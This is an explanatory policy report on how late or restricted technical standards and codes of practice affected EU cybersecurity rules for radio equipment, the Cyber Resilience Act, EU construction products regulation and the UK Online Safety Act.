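CEN and CENELEC wrote three standards, one for each duty. EN 18031-1 covers internet-connected equipment in general. EN 18031-2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including toys, wearables and childcare products. EN 18031-3 covers equipment that handles money or virtual currency. The standards contain requirements, assessment criteria, and sections headed "rationale" and "guidance".

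The European Commission cited all three standards in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* of 28 January 2025, but with restrictions. A restriction means that following the standard does not give a presumption of conformity on the restricted point.

The password restriction applies to all three standards. Suppose a company makes a baby monitor with an app that asks parents to choose a password at setup but lets them skip this step. The password clauses in EN 18031 allow this, so the company can follow the standard exactly and still sell a monitor that streams video from a child's bedroom without a password. The Commission decided that such a product would not deal properly with the risk of strangers gaining access. Under the restriction, the company loses the presumption of conformity if it lets users choose not to "set and use" a password. On that wording, it would probably also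 lose the presumption if parents had to choose a password at first but could switch it off later.

A rival that sells an otherwise identical monitor without the "skip" button keeps the presumption and can assess its own product. The first company has to change its app or go to a notified body. *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, from the testing laboratory IB-Lenhardt, gives the same advice for any device subject to a restriction. A company that reads only the standard, and not the Commission's decision to cite it, could easily miss the restriction.

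The other restrictions vary in how easily a manufacturer can avoid them:

- For toys and childcare products, the presumption is lost if the manufacturer's chosen method of access control does not ensure control by a parent or guardian.
- For equipment that handles money, the criteria for secure software updates give no presumption at all. The standard accepts several methods, such as digital signatures, and the Commission considered none of them sufficient alone to protect financial assets.
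- The "rationale" and "guidance" sections give no presumption because they explain risks and offer examples but do not set specifications.

The baby monitor's maker can solve its problem by removing a button, but a company that makes payment terminals has no such easy solution, because the restriction on updates applies however it designs the product. Even if the company combined several methods, it would have to prove with its own evidence that the combination was secure, and would probably need a notified body.

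The restrictions show that experts can agree on a text that the Commission considers unsafe. The Commission could have refused to cite the standards, but with six months left before the duties began, that would have required every manufacturer to use a notified body. Citing them with restrictions kept self-assessment available for most products, but not for the designs that worried the Commission most.

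### What the extra year cost

The postponement achieved its purpose. The Commission cited the standards about six months after the original start date and six months before the new one. If it had kept the original date, manufacturers would have had no cited standard for about the first six months.

Weak, indirect evidence suggests that any shortage of notified bodies after August 2025 was less serious than the one for medical devices. In March 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, warned of "massive bottlenecks" if standards for a later cybersecurity law were late, and gave medical devices as its example. ZVEI's members make radio equipment, so it would have had a more obvious example if notified bodies had been overwhelmed a few months earlier.

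The extra year also permanently exempted some products from the duties. A baby monitor sold without a password in November 2024, for example, may stay in a child's bedroom for years. The delay did not necessarily lead manufacturers to sell more insecure products, since some were probably improving their products for the new rules anyway, and a device exempt from the requirements can still be secure. But a buyer in that year had to rely on the manufacturer's own choices about security. Unlike under the AI Act, an old model did not remain exempt, because the duties applied to each unit placed on the market from 1 August 2025.

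The radio duties will apply to new products for only about two years and four months. The European Commission (2026) has repealed Delegated Regulation 2022/30 with effect from 11 December 2027, when a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, takes over. Without the postponement, the duties would have applied for three years and four months, so the delay cut their lifetime by roughly 30 per cent. After the repeal takes effect, authorities can still act against non-compliant equipment sold while the duties applied.

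### The Cyber Resilience Act starts with reporting

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products whose normal use involves a connection to a device or network. These include physical products and software sold on its own, such as browsers and password managers. Manufacturers will have to design these products securely, deal with weaknesses discovered later and provide security updates. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027.

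The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. If the baby monitor's maker learns that hackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or another way of reducing the risk becomes available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month.

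A company does not need a technical standard to send such a warning, so lawmakers could start this duty 15 months before the rest. The duty also covers products sold before the law applies in full, which gives some protection to people with older devices. The Digital Omnibus did not separate the AI Act's high-risk duties in this way.

The Commission did not publish its guidance until 27 July, less than seven weeks before reporting began, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance runs to more than 80 pages, with examples and flowcharts. It is not binding, though authorities and notified bodies are expected to use it. The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when a company "becomes aware" of an exploited flaw, and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) had already listed the question of when that happens among the points that needed attention.

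### The standards that missed their dates

The Commission requested standards on 3 February 2025, in a list of 41 items. Some cover particular kinds of product, such as routers, and others cover subjects that matter for all products, such as protection from unauthorised access. CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act* records that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI accepted the request on 3 April and promised to deliver the standards at least a year before the law applied, which would mean by 11 December 2026.

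The promise did not fit the Commission's own timetable. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), 13 of the general items are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. The Commission took about three months to cite the first AI standard, so it is unlikely to cite these in time even if the standards bodies meet their deadline.

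By December 2025, the standards bodies had told the Commission about developments affecting the timing. In July 2026, the Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026), which would move the deadlines for 28 of the 41 items by two months because of "procedural and technical complexities". The stages below are as of autumn 2026 and come mostly from a table by the testing company Applus+ Laboratories.

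| Items requested | Original deadline | Deadline in the July 2026 draft | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles (1 item) | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Published 18 November 2026 |
| Handling vulnerabilities (1) | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | With the Commission for assessment before the formal vote |
| Other general security requirements (13) | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged | In development |
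| Particular products (26) | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Most in or past public enquiry, some still in development |

The deadlines are for adoption, which comes before publication. CEN and CENELEC therefore almost certainly missed the August deadline for the general principles, but they may have met the later one. They clearly missed the August deadline for the standard on vulnerabilities, because the drafters sent their revised text to the Commission only on 3 August and the members still had to vote.

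The product standards missed their original date too. ETSI released 17 drafts on 13 August, covering products from operating systems to connected toys. Comment periods for some ran until mid-November, two weeks after the original deadline. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that final versions were expected by December. Other product standards will take longer. Applus+ expects the smartcard standards to be published in 2027 and gives no date for smart meter gateways.

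These delays are much shorter than those for the AI standards, partly because engineers had much more existing work to build on than the experts working on bias in AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that existing standards covered every requirement in the law at least partly, although there were gaps and no single standard covered everything.

The first standard to appear is one of the most general. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it provides a common framework for managing cybersecurity from a product's design until the end of its support, and more than 30 further standards are being prepared. It will help the baby monitor's maker organise its work, but detailed requirements for the monitor have to come from a product standard. EN 18286, the AI Act's first finished standard, is similarly general.

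The Commission had not cited any standard under the Cyber Resilience Act by 30 July, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The guide expected the Commission to cite one of the general standards, the one on vulnerabilities, so the standard published in November may not be the first to have legal effect.

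### Which manufacturers need an outside check

The law puts products into four groups, and a missing standard affects them differently.

| Group | Examples | Assessment without a cited standard |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Smart light bulbs, connected coffee machines | The manufacturer can assess itself |
| Important, class I | Routers, operating systems, password managers, baby monitors | Outside assessment, unless common specifications or a certification scheme cover the requirements |
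| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | Outside assessment, as it would be with a standard |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | Outside assessment, as it would be with a standard |

ZVEI estimates that about 65 per cent of its members' connected products are in the basic group and about 21 per cent are in class I, and that the class I products could need outside assessment because of a late standard. The figures cover one German industry, and an association of software companies would probably get different ones.

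The companies whose standards will arrive last are therefore not always the most exposed. A smartcard maker needs an outside assessment anyway, so a late standard leaves its assessor with less guidance but does not change the procedure. Makers of identity management systems and certain programmable chips are in a worse position because their products are in class I and Applus+ lists both standards as still in development.

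Today the maker of a baby monitor can assess it without a notified body if the maker follows EN 18031, requires a password and ensures parental control. On 11 December 2027, the cybersecurity duties for radio equipment end and the Cyber Resilience Act applies. If the Commission has not cited ETSI's standard for smart home security products by then, the same monitor will need a notified body.

Certification could substitute for late standards. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline lists a measure for the last quarter of 2026 that would specify how an existing EU cybersecurity certificate gives a presumption of conformity. But an outside body has to issue the certificate, so a router maker would be replacing one outside check with another. The same timeline sets a target for member states to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties begin.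 If they meet it, manufacturers should avoid the shortage of notified bodies that medical device makers faced.

### Calls to stop the clock

German industry wants the Cyber Resilience Act delayed. Heckler and Dose (2026), writing for the BDI, urged the Commission to postpone the law and regretted that its package of digital reforms had left the law out. They cited the large number of standards, "unrealistic timelines", and unfinished work on notified bodies and the law's scope. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, another paper from German industry, proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would hold back EU digital rules until 36 months after their standards are available. *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* (2024), from the machinery makers' association VDMA, had already warned of bottlenecks.

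The Commission has not proposed a postponement. Its July draft changes only the deadlines for the standards bodies, and its timeline still shows full application on 11 December 2027. Some in industry treat that date as settled. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for the cybersecurity duties in the machinery law to move to the same date, so that manufacturers would not have to adapt their products twice.

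A 36-month wait would be very long, given that radio equipment makers had six months between citation and the start of their duties. If the Commission cited ETSI's standards in spring 2027, the duties for those products would begin in spring 2030. ZVEI's concern about redesign is reasonable, since one large chipmaker told ZVEI that it sells about 80,000 models, and each unit sold from December 2027 must comply. But as with the AI Act, companies can start much of the work without a standard, such as listing a product's software components or setting up a way to deliver updates.

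If lawmakers will not move the date, ZVEI would settle for letting makers of class I products assess themselves until the product standards are available. This would be clearly better for buyers than a general delay, because they would get the rest of the law's protection on time and authorities could still act against an insecure router. But company experts help to write the standards, and they would have less reason to finish one if their employers could assess themselves for as long as it was missing. A fixed end date for the exception would reduce that problem.

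Any change of this kind would need a new law. The Commission could amend the date for radio equipment itself because it was in a delegated regulation, but the Cyber Resilience Act's date is in the Act itself, which the Parliament and the Council adopted. If an amendment took as long as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by about the start of April 2027.

### What carried over from EN 18031

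In its 2025 request, the Commission told the standards bodies to build on their work for radio equipment. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the new general standards do so. A company that already meets EN 18031 should therefore find much of the new material familiar.

The Commission also started earlier, requesting the new standards 34 months before the duties were due to begin, compared with two years for the radio standards. The Commission says a draft request was circulating before the law was formally adopted. The earlier start may reflect the trouble with radio equipment, but the Commission had also requested the AI standards before the AI law was final, and those standards were long delayed anyway.

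The Commission's procedure offers better evidence of improvement than the wording of its request. The Commission is assessing the vulnerability standard before the formal vote, when the drafters can still change a clause as weak as the one on passwords. The request told the standards bodies to draft every standard in a way that would make citation easier, and to state which risks each one leaves uncovered. The Commission adopted it six days after citing EN 18031 with restrictions, but drafts of the request were already circulating in 2024, so these instructions may be older than the restrictions.

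The order of work is also sensible. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, warned in May of that year that the product standards would take much longer if work on them had to wait until the general ones were finished. In the final request, most of the general standards are due a year after the product standards. The drafters may later have to revise some product standards to match, but the ones that determine whether a router maker needs a notified body come first. A light bulb maker can more easily wait because it can assess its own products with or without a standard.

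A missing standard can still force a manufacturer to go to a notified body, which caused most of the trouble with radio equipment, but lawmakers left more time. If ETSI finishes its standard for smart home security products at the end of December 2026 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, the baby monitor's maker will have about eight months to adapt before the duties begin, two more than it had with EN 18031.

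## Construction products and the standards that were never cited

Under the Construction Products Regulation, (EU) No 305/2011, a manufacturer must use the cited standard for its product if there is one, even if the standard is badly out of date. A maker of roof tiles cannot ignore the harmonised standard and go to a notified body instead, as a maker of baby monitors can. From early 2019 until at least March 2022, the Commission cited no new or revised standards under this law.

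### Why the standards are compulsory

The Regulation has applied in full since July 2013. It sets almost no requirements for the products themselves, because member states decide how safe a building must be. Two countries can require different levels of fire resistance, but the Regulation is meant to ensure that both measure it in the same way, using the methods in harmonised standards.

Suppose a company makes insulation boards. It uses the methods in the standard to test how well a board keeps heat in and how it behaves in a fire. The company publishes the results in a declaration of performance and puts the CE marking on the board. Other member states must then admit the board without asking for more tests. The marking means only that the company has assessed and declared the board's performance, not that the board is safe in a particular wall. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment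 Report* (2022) found that even some manufacturers misunderstand this.

If each company could choose its own test, an architect could not compare two boards and regulators could not rely on the results in building codes. For this reason, companies and member states surveyed in 2018 and 2019 almost unanimously opposed making the standards voluntary.

The drawback is that the duties exist only where there is a standard. Recruitment software will have to be accurate from December 2027 whether or not there is a standard for it. But if no standard covers a construction product, its maker has nothing to declare under the Regulation unless it asks for an individual assessment. Harlow Consulting's *Evolution of the Construction Product Regulatory Landscape, December 1988* (2024), a study for the UK's product safety regulator, gives the example of radiators, where a standard covers those connected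 to a central heating system but not independent electric ones. The Commission has estimated that standards cover 75 to 80 per cent of construction products, but a British review heard that the figure in the UK was about a third.

### Pyrite under a youth centre

A dispute over crushed stone changed how the Commission treats standards. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid the floors on 225 mm of compacted stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks later appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in 2008.

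The stone contained pyrite, a mineral made of iron and sulphur. The Irish High Court accepted that the stone had expanded with moisture, which Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014) calls "pyrite heave". Tests also showed that stone from the building did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, EN 13242, particularly on sulphur content. The Irish Times' *‘Pyrite heave’ case referred to European Court of Justice* explains that sulphur is a sign of pyrite.

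The Irish Supreme Court was ready to dismiss Irish Asphalt's appeal, but first asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard written by CEN, a private standards body. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice said it could. It reasoned that the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and with it the right to be sold across the EU. Although CEN is private, its standard carries out an EU law, and the process is "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". The court therefore held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law".

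The ruling mattered less for the Dublin dispute, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Irish court hearing a contract case did not have to follow the standard on how or when to test stone. The presumption helps products cross borders, but it does not prove that a supplier delivered what it promised.

### Stricter checks and free access

If standards are part of EU law and the Commission manages the process, it is harder for the Commission to approve a text without reading it closely. In a 2018 communication quoted by Harlow Consulting, the Commission accepted that it must follow the drafting "thoroughly" and check that each standard complies with the legislation. According to the Commission's impact assessment, *James Elliott* and later judgments led its staff to take a more stringent approach.

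The Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org* on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal because there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory later cited that public interest in its complaint about the AI standards.

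The argument for free access is even stronger in construction, where a small tile maker may have to buy the standards it must follow by law. The Commission considered making construction standards free and translating them into every official language, but had dropped the idea by 2022 for lack of money. The 2024 judgment cannot have caused the backlog, because citations had stopped five years earlier.

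### About 140 drafts without citation

According to the Commission's 2019 evaluation, which Harlow Consulting summarise, CEN and CENELEC submitted 218 new or revised construction standards between July 2013 and January 2019. The Commission cited 76, of which only 12 were completely new, and rejected the other 142.

The European Commission's impact assessment gives yearly figures. The last row shows European Technical Assessments, the individual assessments that manufacturers can request.

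| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards CEN offered | 30 | 89 | 57 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 1 |
| Standards the Commission cited | 23 | 25 | 18 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual assessments issued | 383 | 636 | 879 | 1,151 | 1,610 | 1,103 | 1,174 |

The Commission's table shows 94 citations and its evaluation shows 76, though the two cover slightly different periods. Yearly success rates can't be calculated from the table, because the Commission may cite a standard the year after CEN offers it. Six of the nine citations listed for 2018, for example, appeared in early 2019. But both sources show about 140 drafts without a citation.

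The number of standards CEN offered also fell, from 89 in 2015 to one in 2020 (first row). CEN may have seen little point in sending more drafts to be rejected, so the number of rejections probably understates how much work had stopped.

It is less clear when the blockage ended. A 2026 decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, concerns standards under the old Regulation that the Commission first requested in 2021, so the process can take about five years even where it is moving again.

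### Who was at fault?

In its 2022 proposal for a new law, the European Commission attributed the lack of citations mainly to "legal deficiencies" in the draft standards. Some contradicted the Regulation, and others went beyond what the Commission had requested. A technical committee can easily run into a legal problem. When one revised the standard for clay roof tiles, it included a new classification for frost resistance, which required a separate Commission act under the Regulation. The Commission adopted that act in 2017.

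In 2016 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC complained that the Commission's process for answering their questions about a request was "not sufficiently transparent" and had no clear time limit. They recommended allowing at most four to six months to agree a revised request. The Commission has since conceded that delays built up in its own assessments and that a better system would need adequate staff. It also blamed member states, whose budget cuts had left fewer officials on the technical committees to notice when a draft was departing from the law.

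The problem began before *James Elliott*, though the judgment probably made it worse. The Commission failed to cite 67 per cent of drafts in 2014 and 2015, before the ruling. The figure fell to 31 per cent in 2016, then rose to 80 per cent in 2017 and 71 per cent in 2018. Harlow Consulting found very little evidence that the ruling had lengthened delays, and noted that the average time from delivery to citation across all sectors fell from 298 days in 2018 to 121 in 2021. But that average is of little use for judging construction, because it excludes standards that the Commission never cites.

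The requests seem to be a large part of the explanation. The one for crushed stone dates from 1998, so the committees worked from instructions written for the previous law while the Commission judged the results against the 2011 Regulation. In 2020 the Commission began preparing new requests for every family of products, which suggests it had reached a similar conclusion. Only the Commission could replace the requests, though CEN could have drafted its standards more carefully.

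### Old standards, individual assessments and national marks

Most manufacturers kept using the old standard when a new one was not cited. In 2019 there were 444 harmonised product standards, most of them written in the 1990s and early 2000s. CEN often published newer versions, but a company could not use them for its declaration of performance until they were cited. The insulation company might therefore test a board under the old standard to satisfy the law and again under the new one to satisfy a customer. Smith reports that the revision of the cement industry's main standard has dragged on for more than a decade.

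AI companies have too little guidance, whereas the insulation company must follow a detailed text even though the experts who wrote it have already replaced it.

Manufacturers could also request a European Technical Assessment. *Analysis of post-EU Exit European Assessment Documents (EADs)* (2026) describes this as an independent procedure for non-standard products. An assessment body examines the product using a method that the Commission has cited, and the manufacturer can then use the CE marking. Lawmakers meant this route mainly for innovative products, but companies increasingly used it for products that differed only slightly from those covered by an existing standard.

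An individual assessment opens the same markets as a standard, but only for the company that pays for it. If five companies make nearly identical boards, each needs its own assessment. The European Commission must also review the assessment methods, so this route moved some of the work to another queue within the Commission. The Commission's own table shows that the number of assessments tripled between 2014 and 2020 but peaked in 2018, although the Commission described it as growing rapidly.

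National governments filled other gaps with their own marks, certificates and approvals. This is generally illegal for products that a harmonised standard covers, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for imposing extra requirements on such products. But governments remain responsible for the safety of buildings, and if the European standard leaves out a property they consider important, the law gives them no quick way to fix the omission themselves. The Commission expected the national marks to persist as long as the standards were incomplete.

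Unlike the AI Act, the Regulation gave the Commission no power to issue its own technical rules when the standards failed. The impact assessment calls this the lack of a "safety net".

### New powers, used cautiously

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3110* (2024) has applied since 8 January 2026, though the Construction Industry Federation's *Construction Products Regulation 2024* (2026) notes that the transition will be gradual. CEN still writes most of the standards, but citation alone no longer makes them compulsory, and the Commission has to adopt a separate act to do that. Under Article 6, the Commission can also itself set the technical rules for a product.

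The Commission can now also set safety and environmental requirements for products. It may request voluntary standards for these requirements, as it does under the usual EU model. Builders' hardware for escape routes is due to get such requirements in 2029.

An industry proposal went further and asked the Commission to adopt all the technical rules, referring to standards where possible. The Commission rejected this as too radical, because a system with two ways of producing rules is less likely to fail than one with a single way. That is sensible after a period when the main way stopped working, provided the Commission is willing to use the second.

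So far the European Commission has used its new powers mainly for rules that apply to many products. *EU CPR fire performance updates* (2026), by the flame retardant producers' association pinfa, describes two acts on reaction to fire and fire resistance that took effect in May and June 2026. The tests already existed, but the acts prevent countries from using older or different ones. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1310* (2026) sets out which systems of assessment and verification apply to each type of product. None of these acts replaces a missing product standard.

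The European Commission's *(First) CPR Working Plan for 2026-2029* (2025) relies on new requests to the standards bodies. If some of the standards for structural metal products arrive late or fail the Commission's checks, the plan is to request them again, with a deadline in the third quarter of 2027. It does not schedule Commission-written rules instead. By December 2025 the Commission had adopted three of the new requests, covering 21 harmonised standards, less than 5 per cent of the 444 in use in 2019.

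| Products | New standards due | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | Third quarter of 2027 | Act planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Doors and windows | 2028 | Act planned for 2029 |
| Crushed stone and other aggregates | 2029 | No date |
| Washbasins and other sanitary appliances | No date | No date |

All these dates are indicative. The next standard for the product that cracked the floors in Ballymun is due 27 years after CEN approved the one in the court case. Work on the standards for electrical cables is due to begin in 2029. Meanwhile, the old standards stay in force. According to the Croatian Ministry of Physical Planning, Construction and State Assets' *Deadlines, documents and other important information regarding Regulation (EU) 2024/3110*, the Commission withdraws the old references for a product family within a year of the new rules applying to it.

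Environmental groups object that the reform changes too little. The European Environmental Bureau's *Revised EU rules for construction products miss the mark on sustainability* argues that compulsory standards will still come from "industry-dominated fora" with little oversight from EU institutions. The Commission rejected about two-thirds of the drafts, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about oversight. The point about industry is stronger, because the Commission can refuse a weak standard but still depends largely on company experts to write a better one.

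### Costs are unclear, and safety more so

Most of the evidence about the backlog concerns trade and cost, and even that is thin. Small Business Standards' *Construction products manufacturers and contractors urgently need a standardisation system that works* says that outdated standards raise costs, especially for small companies, but that the economic damage "is not yet clear". Researchers found no overall effect of the Regulation on trade between member states, so they had no measured benefit to weigh against the cost of the delay.

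The European Commission acknowledges that data on safety incidents are missing. Even after an accident, it can be hard to tell whether the product was faulty or a builder installed it badly or combined it with the wrong material. The Commission lists plausible dangers, such as escape doors whose locks fail to open, but cannot say how often they occur or whether newer standards would have prevented them. The Ballymun case does not show whether newer standards would have prevented harm, because the stone failed to meet a standard that had been cited.

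The absence of a known disaster also cannot show that the old standards are good enough, because few people are looking for problems. Harlow Consulting cite a 2018 survey of authorities in 28 European countries, in which 52 per cent of the authorities had fewer than ten inspectors for construction products and 38 per cent had no dedicated money for laboratory tests.

The EU still has no harmonised standard for testing how fire spreads up a whole façade, and the Commission doesn't plan to request one until 2027. Until the standard arrives, the same façade may have to pass different fire tests in different countries. This is expensive for manufacturers, but nobody has shown whether it makes the people inside less safe.

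## The UK Online Safety Act and duties that wait for a code

The UK's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. It requires social media, search engines, messaging apps and similar services to protect users from illegal content, and children from other harmful content. But Parliament chose to have the main safety duties take effect only once Ofcom, the communications regulator, had issued codes of practice explaining how to meet them. Similarly, under the EU's construction law, a manufacturer usually has nothing to declare if no harmonised standard covers its product.

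### From draft to duty

The chapter on codes in the Act's *Part 3 Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* sets out the procedure. Ofcom first drafts a code and consults the government, companies, and people who represent users, children and victims of online harm. It must also consult experts in fields such as free expression and law enforcement. Harbottle & Lewis' *Ofcom publishes first code of practice* records that the first consultation, on illegal content, opened soon after the Act passed and closed on 23 February 2024.

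Ofcom then sends its final draft to the responsible minister, the Secretary of State. The minister must lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, unless it needs changes on limited grounds such as national security or public safety, and has no general power to approve or reject it. Either House then has 40 days, not counting longer breaks, to reject the draft. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code without Parliament having to vote to approve it. The code takes effect 21 days later, and the duty starts the same day.

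Carnegie UK (2023) wanted Parliament to remove the minister's power to order changes for "reasons of public policy", and warned that a minister could send a draft code back again and again. The final Act omits that ground but still allows repeated directions. Because the duty does not apply until the first code is in force, repeated directions could delay the protection as well as the text. In 2024, however, the minister pressed for speed. Kyle (2024), in *Tackling illegal content online and implementation of the Online Safety Act*, told Ofcom it was important to have the protections in place "as soon as possible".

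| | Illegal content | Protection of children |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom publishes the final code | 16 December 2024 | 24 April 2025 |
| Companies must finish their risk assessments | 16 March 2025 | 24 July 2025 |
| Safety duties begin | 17 March 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| Time since the Act passed | Nearly 17 months | 21 months |

Ofcom's own work was the longest stage for the illegal content codes. Ofcom received more than 200 responses to its consultation and published the final text almost ten months after the consultation closed. The parliamentary steps took another three months, during which companies could assess their risks.

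The Act gave Ofcom 18 months to submit drafts of the main codes, with one possible extension of up to a year. Ofcom published the first codes four months early and the children's codes just before the deadline. But the Act sets no date on which the duties begin if a code never arrives. For some codes, such as the one on fraudulent advertising, it doesn't set Ofcom a deadline, so the duties that depend on them could be delayed indefinitely.

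### What a platform gains by following the code

The first codes contained more than 40 measures, according to Ofcom's *Time for tech firms to act* (2024). Some apply to every service and others only to larger or riskier ones. For example, the codes recommend that certain platforms hide children's profiles by default and stop strangers from sending children direct messages, to make grooming harder.

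If a chat app popular with teenagers takes all the relevant recommended measures, section 49 of the Act requires Ofcom to treat it as complying with the duty those measures support. This protection is stronger than the EU's presumption of conformity, because section 49 makes no exception for evidence to the contrary. If adults still found ways to groom children on the app, Ofcom would probably have to amend the code before it could demand more under that duty. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models gives companies much less protection.

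The app can also choose its own methods. It might let strangers send messages but scan those messages for signs of grooming. It would then have to consider users' privacy and free expression and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025), keep a record of the measures. Taylor Wessing's *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice now enforceable* (2025) adds that the company must show that its alternative is good enough. Ignoring the code is not in itself a breach, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where relevant.

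Some platforms check age by estimating it from how a user behaves on the service. Ofcom objects that this method works only after a child has used the service for some time. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom tells platforms that rely on such estimates for their child protection duties to either switch to a recognised method or prove with "reliable and compelling evidence" that their own is highly effective.

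### When the code is narrower than the duty

Parliament wrote broad duties, but a platform can meet them by following the narrower list of measures in Ofcom's code. If Ofcom leaves out a useful measure, a platform that follows the code doesn't have to take it. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation made a related complaint about the illegal content codes in *Holes not fixed*, saying that the draft fell short of the "ambition, spirit and intent" of the Act and that the final version had the same gaps. Al Shemary (2025) reported in *New Ofcom powers for online safety come into force* that charities were still warning of "major gaps" in the legislation when the duties began.

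Ofcom replied that the codes were "a firm foundation on which to build" and that the largest and riskiest platforms were not yet using many of the measures. It promised to consult on additions in spring 2025. This defence is fair, since a more ambitious first edition would probably have taken longer and delayed the duties further.

The additions have been slow, however. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated in November 2026, shows that it consulted on them in April and June 2025 and decided on most only on 16 November 2026. Substantial amendments go through the same parliamentary process as a new code, so the additions could hardly take effect before 2027. Until then, a platform that follows the existing codes complies, even though Ofcom has already concluded that they should require more.

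Ofcom's chief executive, Dawes (2024), addressed the delay in *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State*, answering that the regulator was on track to meet Parliament's timetable. She added that Ofcom had reminded companies in August 2024 that they could act before the duties began.

### The riots of summer 2024

That reminder came during riots across the country. On 29 July 2024, nine months after the Act passed, an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours, and riots followed, many targeting mosques and migrants.

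Ofcom had little power to intervene. Its *Open letter to UK online service providers* pointed to older rules that required video-sharing platforms to protect users from videos likely to incite violence or hatred. But those rules covered only videos on platforms based in the UK.

In her letter that October, Dawes described a "clear connection" between online activity and the violence. Some platforms had dealt with tens of thousands of illegal or harmful posts. Most had acted quickly, but the response was uneven. Ofcom did not try to establish whether any platform would have broken the new duties, because those duties were not in force. Dawes was confident that the draft codes would have given Ofcom "a firm basis for urgent engagement" with companies. This is a modest claim about what Ofcom could have asked of platforms, and it does not include an estimate of how much less illegal content people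 would have seen.

In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found little evidence that the Act would have made a difference if it had been fully in force. Representatives of Meta, TikTok and X could not tell the committee whether the Act would have changed their response. The minister for online safety, Baroness Jones, said, however, that it would have made a "real" and "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts.

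The minister and the committee were partly talking about different posts. Calling on people to set fire to a mosque is illegal, and platforms would have had a duty to remove such posts quickly. Repeating a false story about the attacker's immigration status is usually legal, and the Act was not designed to deal with it. The minister is probably right that some incitement would have been removed sooner, but the committee has the better argument about the false story that helped start the riots. The police inspectorate also doubted that the Act could do much during fast-moving disorder, according to Newswav's *Tech firms must act to stop spread of illegal content*.

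The first codes also lacked a specific measure for such emergencies. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply from June, dates the start of work on such a measure to 23 October 2024, the day after Dawes's letter. Ofcom consulted on it in June 2025 and published its decision on 9 June 2026, nearly 20 months after starting. Disorder broke out in Belfast the same day. Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's X not facing action from UK government over posts* (2026) reported that the new measure still had to spend 40 days before Parliament.

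The disorder in Belfast was the first comparable test with the illegal content duties in force. Ofcom again began with an open letter to companies, but this time it could also investigate and fine them. In a further reply dated 15 July, Ofcom refused to confirm or deny that it had considered enforcement over the disorder. It is therefore too early to tell whether the duties made platforms respond better than they had in 2024.

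### Age checks rose, but exposure hardly changed

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In very serious cases it can ask a court to block a site. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2025) reports that Ofcom launched an enforcement programme of at least 12 months when the illegal content duties began. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened another programme, on intimate images shared without consent, and on 26 October it began investigating two adult sites.

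The clearest change since the duties began is in age checks. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance following publication* (2026) reports more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Most of these services evidently did not check ages on a large scale until they were required to.

Pornography sites changed most. The ten most popular in the UK now check ages, as do most of the top 100, though the top ten account for only a quarter of UK visits to adult sites. Pornhub reported 77 per cent fewer UK visitors since age checks began, according to BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Some of those people may have moved to sites without checks or used a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country.

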